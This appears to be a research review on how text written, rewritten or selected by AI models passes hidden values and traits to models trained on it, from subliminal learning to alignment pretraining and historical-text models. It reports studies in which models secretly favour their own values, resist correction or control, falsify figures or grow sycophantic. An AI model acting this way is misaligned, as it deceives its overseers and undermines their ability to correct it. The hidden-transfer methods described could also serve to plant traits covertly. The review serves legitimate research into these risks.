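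Someone checking the training data could spot the first problem by reading a few columns. A biased rewrite or selection is harder to notice because each column looks reasonable on its own, and nobody would think to check algebra text for opinions about lying.

### What assistants write when asked for opinions

Assistants have a recognisable outlook even when they are playing someone else. In *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), models answered survey questions as invented respondents. Of the real people surveyed, 33.2% said they were "quite interested" in politics, compared with 79.7% of the people Gemini played and 88.6% of those GPT-5-mini played. The simulated people also leaned towards caring about the environment and away from authoritarian views. The study can't separate the effect of post-training from that of the prompts. But it cites Grief-Albert and colleagues (2026),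 who found that base models' survey answers were closer to people's than those of their post-trained versions, and kept more of the differences between groups.

Assistants from different companies also tend to make the same arguments. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Collapse*, gave five leading models 195 questions that *The New York Times* had put to invited writers. They counted an argument as unique if no other essay in the comparison made substantially the same one. 65.3% of the human arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. Asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended keeping basic hygiene and giving up the pursuit of total sterility, as did two of the nine human writers. Other writers discussed religious purification or how ideas of hygiene differ between cultures.

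The 3.4% comes from comparing one typical argument per model, so it measures how much the models agree with one another. A developer who mixes text from five teachers may therefore get less variety than expected. The newspaper presumably picked writers who disagreed with one another, so ordinary web text may be less varied than the human figure suggests.

Asking the models for variety helped, but each one still covered only 50% to 55% of the distinct human arguments, and all five together covered 73.9%. Together they covered 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made, but only 67.8% of those that a single person had made. Rare views are also the first to disappear in model collapse, but here much of the loss happens before a student model trains on the text. On questions with two clear sides, 63.4% of the models' essays took a strong position, compared with 76.1% of the human essays.

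The choice of generating model matters even when developers write documents to instil a value. For *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), researchers gave three small models the same instructions and trained Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 examples from each. The examples from a Gemini model were best at instilling compassion for animals.

### Rewriting and selecting human text

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that when people asked a model only to edit a finished essay, it changed the argument as well as the style. Rephrasing may therefore pass on a model's values, though it should be safer than free generation because people supplied the content. A developer could filter out rewrites that change the meaning, but the wording alone might still carry a preference.

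*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) tested whether a model can pass on a preference through paraphrases of unrelated text. The researchers told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved a particular animal, and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences about other things, such as how microscopes work. A second model scored each paraphrase for accuracy, and the researchers discarded any that scored 0.95 or less out of 1 or contained words connected with the animal. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases and asked it to name its favourite animal.

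Students of the dolphin-loving teacher chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than students of a neutral teacher. The difference was 11.1 points for eagles, under three points for elephants and wolves, and not clearly above zero for owls. The effect was about as large when the sentences insulted the animal. When a dolphin-loving teacher paraphrased lines calling dolphins "vicious bullies", its students still came to prefer dolphins by 18.1 points.

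In this experiment, the teacher and student were the same model, and the student trained on the same paraphrases ten times. No person checked the full set for small differences in meaning. Still, the result suggests that a faithful paraphrase can carry attitudes other than the original writer's.

Some attitudes also pass between unrelated models. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports that positive feelings about Catholicism, New York City and Stalin transferred to models from other families through normal-looking text. Gisler and colleagues point out that some associations with these subjects remained in the text after filtering, so its content may explain part of the effect.

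A teacher can even pass on a trait without writing anything, as experiments in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) show. The researchers started with 740,000 pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better. A small teacher model scored each pair twice, with and without an instruction $s$ to have some trait, such as flattering the user. If $x$ is the prompt, $y^+$ the better answer and $y^-$ the worse one, the pair's score is

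$$w = \log\frac{p(y^+ \mid x, s)}{p(y^- \mid x, s)} - \log\frac{p(y^+ \mid x)}{p(y^- \mid x)}$$

Suppose the teacher normally assigns the better answer twice the probability of the worse one, but six times the probability when instructed to flatter. The score is then $\log 6 - \log 2$, or about 1.1. The researchers used these scores to select 25,000 pairs and trained several other models to prefer the better answer in each pair. All of these models became more sycophantic than models trained on randomly selected pairs. The same method made models misaligned when the instruction described misalignment.

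Even when a developer avoids synthetic text, as Microsoft AI did, the models that filtered the corpus could have influenced it through the passages they kept. The influence would probably be much weaker than in this experiment, where the researchers kept about 3% of the data and chose it for the trait. The same work describes a method that uses the selected data to recover a prompt reflecting the hidden trait, so a developer could check for such an influence.

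### Owls in lists of numbers

A model can pass on a trait through data that has no visible connection with it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers such as "285, 574, 384". They removed every answer that didn't fit a strict format, then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the rest. With GPT-4.1 nano, the copy named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often after the fine-tuning.

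*Nature* published the full paper in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. It reports the same effect when the teacher writes code or the reasoning for mathematics problems, and when the trait is misalignment. Cloud and colleagues had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. They also read many of the examples and asked other models to look for signs of the trait, but neither method reliably found any.

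The trait passed from GPT-4.1 nano to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano, but not to Qwen2.5, another developer's model. It also passed between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which Cloud and colleagues think were trained from the same partly trained model. The numbers therefore seem to contain patterns that affect only closely related models, rather than a code for "owl" that would affect any model.

A toy model with two parameters, $a$ and $b$, shows how this can happen. Its output on number prompts is $a + b$, and its liking for owls is $b$. Training the teacher to like owls raises $b$ by 0.1, which raises its number output by 0.1. The student starts from the original $a$ and $b$ and is trained only to match the teacher's numbers. The numbers don't show which parameter changed, so training raises both by 0.05. The student now matches the teacher's numbers, and its liking for owls has risen by 0.05. In an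 unrelated model, liking for owls might be $-b$, so the same training would make it like owls less.

Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this. Suppose that learning the trait moved the teacher's parameters by a small amount $\Delta$ from the shared starting point. Its outputs on any set of prompts then change by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ records how much each output responds to each parameter. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its parameters move by $\eta J^{\top} J \Delta$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Multiplying this by $\Delta$ tells us whether the student moved in the teacher's direction:

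$$\Delta \cdot \left(\eta J^{\top} J \Delta\right) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher. It moves the student closer whenever learning the trait changed the teacher's outputs on those prompts, whatever the prompts are about. The two models must share a starting point because $J$ has to be the same for both.

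The proof covers only one small step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the proof doesn't guarantee later steps will go in the same direction, particularly if the teacher has moved far from the starting point.

Researchers have studied longer training in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes the set-up, which comes from Cloud and colleagues. The network has outputs for the digits and extra outputs that mean nothing. Both depend on the same internal layers, so when the teacher learns to recognise digits, its extra outputs change too. The student is trained only to copy those extra outputs on random noise, yet it becomes able to recognise digits. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, found that the pull towards the teacher's ability was weak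 but stayed positive throughout this training.

The effect also occurs in models that process images, which matters because developers use such models to label and caption video. In *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a teacher model with a preference for certain animals produced number labels for an unrelated task. A student model that started from the same model picked up part of the preference, and its wording became slightly more like the teacher's.

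### Whether the effect survives ordinary training

Pretraining changes all of a model's parameters, while many of these experiments changed very few. They used LoRA, a cheaper kind of fine-tuning that leaves each original table of weights $W_0$ alone and learns a small correction to it:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $B$ and $A$ are narrow tables, $\alpha$ scales the correction, and the rank $r$ limits how complicated the correction can be.

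Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the transfer depended heavily on this rank. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8, and a preference for eagles at rank 64. Very low and very high ranks worked poorly, and the transfer disappeared under full fine-tuning, which trains all the parameters. Full fine-tuning also failed to produce the transfer in the three open models tested for *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026).

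The student's preference also depended on the prompt. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model that preferred wolves, with Qwen's standard introduction ("You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud...") before each example. At the best rank, the student chose wolves 50.4% of the time when the same introduction preceded the question and 12.9% of the time without it. Much of the preference seemed to be tied to the word "Qwen". Pretraining documents have no such shared introduction, so a trait might have no common cue to become tied to.

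The effect no longer seems to be just an artifact of LoRA. The same Qwen model also acquires such preferences under full fine-tuning if the learning rate is right and the training set is much larger, up to a million examples instead of 10,000. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) also reports the effect with full fine-tuning in a much smaller model. The dependence on matching prompts is still a good reason to doubt that a hidden preference would show up in every conversation.

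More data can also make a trait more specific. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, gave each of 16 teachers a different favourite animal. With 1,000 training examples, the intended animal gained more than every alternative in only two of the 16 cases. A tiger-loving teacher might produce a student that liked lions. With 40,000 examples, the intended animal gained the most in 14 cases. Repeating examples was less effective than adding new ones.

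In another test, Dong and colleagues instructed the teacher model to be evil. Its students gave unsafe answers 10.7% of the time after training on 10,000 examples and 33.7% after 40,000, compared with 2.0% for a control. A developer could therefore test a small sample of synthetic data, find nothing wrong, and still have a problem with the full set.

### Teachers that disagree about harm

A model's favourite animal is easy to test but has little to do with how the model treats people. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, tested something much closer to a disposition. They trained two versions of Qwen3-32B on the same 22 short scenarios, one to accept a risk of harm to people and the other to avoid it. Both versions then answered ordinary science and mathematics questions. Tang and Yen kept only correct answers, using the same questions for both versions, and trained smaller models on them.

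The researchers tested the students with ManagerBench, in which a model running an operation must choose between meeting its objective and avoiding a stated risk of harm to people. The harm-avoiding teacher chose the safer option in 56.3% of cases and the harm-accepting teacher in 24.9%, a difference of 31.4 percentage points. The difference was nearly as large in Qwen2.5-7B, an older model from the same developer, and somewhat smaller in IBM's Granite-4.1-8B.

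| Student and training text | Safer choice, harm-avoiding teacher | Safer choice, harm-accepting teacher | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, all tokens | 58.7% | 31.0% | 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, random tokens masked | 58.1% | 31.0% | 27.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, divergence tokens masked | 51.3% | 31.7% | 19.6 |
| Granite-4.1-8B, all tokens | 51.5% | 28.1% | 23.5 |
| Granite-4.1-8B, random tokens masked | 53.6% | 27.5% | 26.1 |
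| Granite-4.1-8B, divergence tokens masked | 46.3% | 36.8% | 9.5 |

A divergence token is one where the two teachers would have continued the same text differently. Only about 2% of the tokens were divergence tokens, and most were ordinary words, such as "spread" or "rather" from one teacher and "hold" or "outcome" from the other. When Tang and Yen left these tokens out of the training loss, the gap shrank by 29% for Qwen2.5-7B and 59% for Granite. Leaving out the same number of random tokens made little difference.

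Granite comes from a different model family, so Cloud and colleagues' theorem, which assumes shared starting weights, can't explain its shift. The teachers' wording must contain something that different models respond to in similar ways. It might be a faint difference in tone, with one teacher's answers sounding slightly bolder or more careful than the other's even when the topic is chemistry.

The effect persisted when another model paraphrased the answers. In all nine combinations of paraphrasing model and student, the harm-avoiding teacher's student was still the more cautious one. Later preference training made the students more cautious overall, but students of the harm-accepting teacher still avoided harm less often than students of the unmodified Qwen model.

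When Tang and Yen repeated the experiment with two versions of a Mistral model, the teachers differed by 26.8 points, almost as much as the Qwen teachers did, but the transfer was much weaker, and Granite's students hardly differed. Nobody knows why, so knowing a teacher's disposition isn't enough to predict what its students will learn. The teachers also had no consistent effect on whether students refused harmful requests. Students of the harm-avoiding Qwen teacher became more reluctant to act even when only property was at risk, so part of what they learned may have been general caution rather than concern for people.

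### Majority opinions that grow

A teacher model's opinions may already exaggerate those in its own training data. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected American survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, disagreed. They post-trained base models on mixtures of the two groups' answers, varying one group's share from 0% to 100%, then tested which group's answers the models favored.

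On questions that the training covered, all the models exaggerated the imbalance in their training answers. If 70% of those answers came from Democrats, the model gave the Democrats' answer more than 70% of the time. On other questions, the models' answers shifted in the same direction but by less. The exaggeration also appeared in the probabilities the models assigned to each possible answer, so it wasn't only a result of always giving the most probable one.

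The post-training method mattered more than the choice of model. Ending with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, produced less exaggeration than ending with supervised fine-tuning or direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one answer over another. Letting the models reason before answering largely removed the exaggeration, though they still favoured whichever group had supplied more answers.

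Liu and colleagues then used some of these models as teachers. Two versions of Llama-3.1-8B with opposite opinions each answered 5,000 questions from sets that test common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics. Three smaller models, two from other families, learned from the answers. For every student model and every set of questions, the two teachers' students differed in opinion, on average, in the same direction as their teachers. This held even on survey topics left out of the teachers' opinion training. Even answers to the general-knowledge questions, which are multiple choice, shifted students' opinions.

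These survey answers are closer to stated opinions than to conduct, but they show how a majority view could grow in two steps, first when post-training exaggerates it in the teacher and then when the teacher labels data for students. A developer who used only mathematics from such a teacher might reasonably assume that the data wouldn't affect a student's politics.

### One assistant's outlook in place of many

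Suppose 60% of human writers favour one side of a moral question and 40% the other, while 95% of an assistant's text on the question favours the majority side. If 30% of a student model's training text comes from that assistant and the rest from people, the majority side's share rises to about 70% (0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 95). If all the text comes from the assistant, the share is 95%. In both cases the training text would still include the minority view, but it would have far fewer examples of how people defend it.

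An obvious remedy is to have the teacher write from the perspectives of many different people. This works only if the teacher can still express views other than its own. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested this with everyday decisions that have two reasonable answers, such as one that puts individual freedom first and one that puts the group first. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, a Llama model and a Gemma model towards one side of each disagreement. Each model soon chose that side on nearly all new questions when the prompt didn't ask for a particular view.

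With more training, the models also became worse at taking the other side when the prompt explicitly told them to, even on topics the training didn't cover, such as work and family. In most of the failures, the model could no longer identify which answer matched the view it was supposed to take. In only a small share did it identify the right answer but choose the other one.

A teacher like this would be a poor source of text with varied outlooks. If a developer asked it to write a column in the voice of a grandmother who expects guests to refuse food at first, the column might sound like her but recommend taking the food straight away. Every column in the data would have a different name and tone, so the developer could easily overestimate how many outlooks the data contained.

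Commercial assistants are probably less narrow than the models that Dierking and colleagues trained on only one side to isolate the effect. Even some of those models could still argue for the other side in their own words after they had stopped choosing it in multiple-choice questions. But the essay experiments suggest that commercial models have the problem too. Kim, Chang and colleagues gave them a human writer's main argument, a short biography and the tone to use, and the models' supporting reasons were still less varied than people's.

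The loss is at least partly reversible. Training the models only to recognise which answer expresses which view restored much of their ability to take the other side, while mostly preserving their default view. Dierking and colleagues also propose a training method that rewards good answers while keeping the mix of views close to the developer's target. A simpler option might be to generate text with a base model, since its survey answers tend to be closer to people's. But that text would contain more of the dishonesty and cruelty that post-training suppresses, so the developer would have to filter it, and the filter would introduce its own biases.

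One assistant's outlook could therefore replace many human ones if a developer trained mostly on its text and relied on prompts for variety.

### From fine-tuning to pretraining

Most of these experiments fine-tuned a finished assistant on data from a single teacher, whereas a pretrained model starts from random parameters, learns from many sources at once, and then goes through post-training. A pretraining corpus can also hold 15 trillion tokens, while Gisler and colleagues' 10,000 paraphrases come to about 200,000, at perhaps 20 tokens each.

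The experiments by Tang, Anand and Paulo come closest to pretraining because they used small base models with no post-training. The researchers fine-tuned teachers to prefer an animal, had them write number sequences, and trained other base models, the students, on the numbers. They chose models that shared some parts of their history but not others, so they could check which parts matter for passing on the preference. They counted a run as a clear success if the student gave the animal a higher probability than every control student did.

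| Teacher and student | Runs with clear success | Typical rise in those runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and corpus | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

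Hidden transfer can therefore happen without shared starting weights, contrary to what the earliest results suggested, but it is far weaker. A new model trained from random weights on an older model's text would normally have different starting weights from its teacher, so this kind of transfer should be weak. The risk is greater when a developer midtrains or fine-tunes a model on text from another version of the same model. In the Pythia models, the larger effects often came after so much training that the student's general language ability had suffered.

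Models become better at picking up a hidden preference during pretraining. When Tang and colleagues used partly trained models as students, number sequences had little effect on those from early in pretraining and a much larger effect on later ones. If this also holds in real pretraining, synthetic text might pass on little of a hidden preference early in the run and more near the end. The timing also depends on the training method. In a second set of experiments, students that learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, instead of from text, could pick up a preference after less than 3% of pretraining.

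Whether a trait passes to the student also depends on the kind of trait. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, compared general knowledge with a narrow habit. They trained one teacher on school science questions and had it write number sequences. A small student that trained on these numbers improved from 50.0% to 56.3% on new science questions, but its score fell to 47.4% when it trained instead on numbers from a teacher without the science training. Larger students gained much less. Other teachers had learned to refuse any request that contained a hidden trigger, and did so at least 99% of the time. Students that trained on those teachers' text almost never picked up the habit, but students that trained on the teachers' full output probabilities often did.

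If dispositions behave the same way, a teacher's general caution or bluntness would pass through ordinary text more easily than a behavior that appears only in rare circumstances. A teacher that falsifies figures only when its job is at risk might pass on very little of that tendency, because the algebra it writes would look the same as an honest model's.

None of these studies pretrained a model from scratch on text from teachers with opposed values, so the size of the effect at that scale is unknown. Mixing in human text should dilute a teacher's influence, and using several teachers may cancel out some of their individual quirks, but it wouldn't cancel what they have in common. For example, a student trained on one unusually bold teacher and one unusually careful one may end up somewhere in between. But if all the teachers recommend the same moderate compromise, adding another only gives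 the student more examples of it.

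## Experiments that changed the pretraining text and measured behaviour

Two research groups have pretrained matched language models from scratch, changing a small part of the text, and then measured which actions the models chose. Their experiments are the closest existing tests of whether pretraining content shapes dispositions. Several other groups have trained models only on old books and newspapers, but have measured those models' values much less thoroughly.

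### Adding documents about well-behaved AI

Marks and colleagues worry that a model playing an AI character will draw on stories about murderous machines. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether pretraining text about AI shifts a model's alignment prior, the range of good and bad behaviour it draws on when playing a given character.

Researchers pretrained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens of web text and then midtrained them on 50 billion more. One version used ordinary text. For another, the researchers used a keyword filter to remove documents about AI, about 9% of the pretraining text, and repeated other documents to fill the gap. The remaining two kept all the ordinary text and added about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and film plots. These documents showed AI systems behaving badly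 in one version and behaving well, often after considering the bad option, in the other.

The test consisted of 4,174 questions, each with a situation and two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can either build in the goals its developers specified or secretly make the successor loyal to the model's own values. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from published material on AI safety. For each of the 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts, Tice and colleagues generated about 2,800 synthetic documents of each kind, showing an AI in a similar situation. They generated none for the 1,503 questions based on a textbook.

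| Pretraining text (% of misaligned choices) | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | After post-training, article questions | After post-training, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 | 35 | 29 |
| Documents about AI filtered out | 31 | 22 | 31 | 25 |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51 | 40 | 27 | 19 |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9 | 6 | 13 | 10 |

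The documents about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect, cutting misaligned choices on the article questions from 45% to 9%, even though the model still trained on all the ordinary text about scheming machines. In the earlier example of the two clerks, this is like giving the honest clerk more weight while keeping the dishonest clerk in the data.

The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. Guessing would give 50%, so the ordinary model had only a slight preference for the aligned action. Adding documents about misaligned AI changed its score by six points on the article questions and not at all on the textbook questions. Filtering made more difference, but the filter was deliberately broad. It removed any document that mentioned OpenAI, so it also removed a good deal of text about software, science and military affairs. It isn't clear why the filtered model chose the aligned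 action more often. A model trained on little text about AI may rely instead on text about people at work, most of whom don't sabotage their employers. This is only a guess, but it would count in favour of ordinary human writing.

### How much survived post-training

Tice and colleagues then post-trained all four models in the same way, on 2.15 million example conversations followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The gap between the ordinary model and the one with aligned documents narrowed but stayed large. On the article questions, the ordinary model scored 35% and the other scored 13%. When the prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, they scored 34% and 9%.

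Surprisingly, the model trained on the misaligned documents behaved better than the ordinary model after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that familiarity with bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. But the model did better only when they spread the documents through all of pretraining and midtraining, not when they added them later.

| When the documents were added (% of misaligned choices, article questions) | Synthetic tokens | Aligned documents, base model | Aligned documents, after post-training | Misaligned documents, base model | Misaligned documents, after post-training |
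|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9 | 13 | 51 | 27 |
| In midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6 | 24 | 67 | 45 |
| After midtraining | 0.5 billion | 1 | 15 | 74 | 46 |

For base models, documents seen later in training had more effect, probably because less training followed to dilute them. Half a billion tokens at the very end had nearly as much effect on the post-trained model as eleven times as many spread throughout training. Each row comes from a single training run, and the published error margins cover variation between prompt wordings but not between runs, so the gap between 13% and 15% could easily be chance.

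Ai2's OLMo 3 7B, which was trained without any of these documents, chose the misaligned action in 15% of the article questions. This suggests that other training can produce scores similar to those from the targeted documents. However, the OLMo model and the ordinary model aren't directly comparable, because OLMo is also more capable, averaging 66% on seven capability tests compared with 49%. Training on the targeted documents lowered the average capability score slightly, by two to four points.

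### How closely the questions resembled the documents

A model trained on 2,800 accounts of an AI making almost the same decision might just repeat the ending. If so, the article questions measure its memory of a type of story more than its disposition.

The results on the textbook questions weaken this objection, because misaligned choices fell from 40% to 6% even though those questions had no matching documents. But the same model wrote both sets of questions, in the same format and about the same kinds of danger. In many of the published examples, the aligned choice is to report something to the people in charge. A model could do well on both sets by learning that AI systems in such situations report problems, which would be a useful but fairly specific disposition.

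Tice and colleagues also trained on stories, which worked much less well than their documents about high-stakes decisions. They rewrote 5,219 public-domain stories to include a kind AI, for example giving Huckleberry Finn a cheerful and loyal AI companion. Another 28,872 stories were about a virtuous character with an invented name, and the researchers later asked the model to act as that character. The second approach had some effect, but both may have been weaker because the stories were less like the test, or because most of their words were about plot and scenery. The experiment can't separate these explanations, though OpenAI's finding that the same documents had less effect on less similar tests supports the first.

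Two further results suggest that the change was narrow. The base models hardly differed on a test of five broad personality traits. When Tice and colleagues fine-tuned the post-trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, all four became broadly misaligned, and the documents about good AI did not consistently protect them.

The experiment is good evidence that pretraining text can influence what a model chooses when it has a chance to deceive its developers or resist their control. It is much weaker evidence about whether the model would return £50 to a customer who had overpaid, because the documents and the questions were about how AI systems behave in dramatic situations.

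### Moral reflections inside ordinary documents

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, tried to teach broader values. They wrote a constitution, a set of principles on matters such as autonomy and manipulation, and had a model use it to comment on 51.4 million web documents. These comments, called reflections, are in the first person and average 53 tokens. They inserted each one at a random point in its document, after a special marker that later introduces the assistant's answers in conversation. For example, partway through a forum thread about getting money out of a lonely relative, the assistant might remark that the plan exploits her trust.

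The researchers added reflections to every document that a classifier had flagged as harmful and to an equal amount of harmless text. About 10% of the documents received reflections, but the reflections made up only 0.55% of the training tokens. Like Tice and colleagues' documents, they were a small addition to ordinary text.

The main models had 3 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens. The ordinary baseline's training data had no reflections, and a filtered baseline did not train on the harmful documents. One model trained on the reflections throughout pretraining, a second trained on the same reflections only in midtraining, and a third did both. All five then had the same post-training, on assistant answers that expressed the constitution's values.

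Minder and colleagues tested whether the values carried over to new situations by using dilemmas that neither the reflections nor the post-training had targeted. In one, an AI discovers that someone has fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug. It can report this, or hide it so that patients keep getting the drug. They also wrote multiple-choice questions about the constitution, including a hard set that a small outside model couldn't answer without seeing the principles.

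| Advantage of the model with reflections from the start (percentage points) | Over no reflections, smaller models | Over no reflections, larger models | Over late reflections, smaller models | Over late reflections, larger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding the risky choice in dilemmas | 2 | 18 | 4 | 19 |
| Hard questions about the constitution | 6 | 18 | 7 | 14 |

The smaller models had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens. Starting early barely changed their choices in the dilemmas, but it changed the larger models' choices a lot. Starting late did not improve the choices at either scale. If the advantage of starting early keeps growing with scale, experiments on small models will underestimate how much pretraining content matters. But two sizes are not enough to establish a trend, and the published intervals again leave out variation between training runs. Both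 of the larger models that started early did well, but their training data was identical until midtraining, so their results are not independent evidence that starting early helps.

The models were also too weak to discuss the dilemmas reliably. When Minder and colleagues asked them to answer the constitution questions by letter, they picked the first option about 95% of the time. The researchers therefore rotated the options and compared the probabilities the models assigned to each. This is a reasonable way to detect a preference, but a model that slightly prefers the honest option in a multiple-choice question may still act dishonestly in a long task.

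### What the reflections taught

On the dilemmas, the early model was only 2.8 points better than the ordinary one at the end of pretraining, but 18.2 points better after post-training. The benefit also depended on the post-training examples. When Minder and colleagues kept the prompts but used ordinary assistant answers, the early model lost its special advantage on the dilemmas. In line with Marks and colleagues' account, the reflections seem to have given the model a character that post-training could select, but only if the post-training examples favoured it.

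One test shows more directly that the early model carried something over from pretraining into its role as an assistant. The researchers removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution, then gave the models prompts that called for it. The early model still cited the missing article about 21% as often as it did after the full post-training. The ordinary model never cited it, since it had never seen the article. However, citing a principle doesn't show that a model would act on it.

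The one worrying exception was in dilemmas about accepting correction from people, where the ordinary model was the least misaligned. A model that has learned to put truth and justice first may resist instructions that conflict with those values. The number of such dilemmas was limited, so this result may be noise, but a model with better values can be harder to control.

The form of the reflections also mattered. On the constitution test, smaller models trained with third-person reflections or plain summaries did little better than those trained with no reflections. The same was true of first-person reflections when the researchers stopped the model from learning to predict the harmful documents around them. The model seems to have gained from learning the harmful human writing and the reflections together. That fits Tice and colleagues' results, in which adding good examples worked much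 better than removing bad ones.

The two papers' findings differ on timing, however. Tice and colleagues found that a small amount of text at the end produced most of the effect, while Minder and colleagues found that late reflections did not change responses to the dilemmas. A possible explanation is that late text is enough to teach a model how to respond in familiar situations, while a value that applies more widely takes longer to form. Minder and colleagues' tests of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a model, fit this explanation. Late reflections protected against jailbreaks at least as well as early ones, and refusing a harmful request is a fairly recognisable task. But the two groups used different documents, models and tests, any of which could also explain the difference.

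### Models trained only on old writing

If pretraining text shapes values, a model trained only on text from 1913 should have some of the values common in 1913. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) points out that prompting a modern model to pretend it is in 1913 doesn't reliably remove its information about later events, so prompting is a poor substitute for training on text from the period.

The largest such model is probably talkie, with 13 billion parameters. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers and court cases. They also trained a twin on modern web text, using the same architecture and amount of computing. Every token in talkie's corpus was meant to be human writing from the period, so comparing the two models could show how much a model's norms depend on which people wrote its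 text.

So far, Levine and colleagues have reported how the twins compare on language, numeracy and knowledge. On values, they say only that talkie reflects the culture of its texts and can produce offensive output. The conversational version would be a poor guide to the values of 1930, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged its answers during post-training, and a smaller version wrote in listicles after this process. The base models avoid that problem, and talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* offers the modern twin for controlled comparisons. The base models are still not perfectly matched, because errors in scanned text made the old writing harder to learn from, and enough later material got into the training text to give talkie some knowledge of the United Nations.

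Ranke-4B, from the University of Zurich, could allow a finer comparison. According to daily.dev, it is a family of 4-billion-parameter models trained on 80 billion tokens of historical text, with cutoffs in 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946. SourceForge's *History LLMs* describes them as "aggregate witnesses" that could help researchers explore how people of each period discussed norms. If the 1939 and 1946 models differed in how they judged a soldier who obeys a criminal order, for instance, writing from the war years would be a likely cause. This experiment is promising, but it has not yet been used to measure the models' values.

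The most specific evidence that models pick up the values of a period comes from two much smaller models trained on Polish writing from before 1918. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) reports that both continued the phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia" as a newspaper column. One produced the antisemitic stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The other imitated a demographic analysis and invented contradictory numbers. A neutral opening about news from Warsaw led to a birth notice.

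This shows that the models learned the prejudice well enough to reproduce it. But the prompt raised the subject, and the evidence consists of one such sample, one neutral sample and a screen of neutral prompts. These don't show how often the prejudice would appear unprompted, or whether an assistant built on the model would treat a Jewish customer worse. A modern model can also reproduce an antisemitic column if its training data included enough of them. To show a difference in disposition, someone would have to compare how matched historical and modern models behave in the same situation.

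Other projects have mostly measured whether a model's style or factual knowledge fits its period. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,344 historical events. *TimeCapsule* (Grigorian and Yaghoobian, 2026) asked two humanities scholars to judge a model trained on Victorian prose. Both mistook about 40% of the genuine Victorian excerpts for machine writing, so experts may be unreliable judges of whether a model's moral views are authentic to the period.

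The method of testing can change the result too. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared models on questions about English-language life between 1831 and 1930. Models trained only on historical text did best when scored on the probability they assigned to suitable answers, but commercial models did better when they had to write the answers themselves. No model's portrayal of the past was fully persuasive. A historical model may therefore have learned the norms of its time without being able to express them well.

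These models show that human text doesn't come with one fixed set of values. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical writing. A developer who ran short of modern text might want to use it, but replacing recent forums and newspapers with historical writing could change a model's norms more than adding video to the recent text would.

### Whether a model could come to distrust its training

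The online post *Alignment pretraining could backfire* argues that pretraining on documents about well-behaved AI might improve today's models but make more capable ones worse. The events in a fabricated news story about such an AI appear nowhere else in the corpus, and a more capable model might detect this. It would also have learned from genuine documents that its developers worry about AI and try to control it. It might then take on the character of a child who rebels after discovering that its parents lied about the world.

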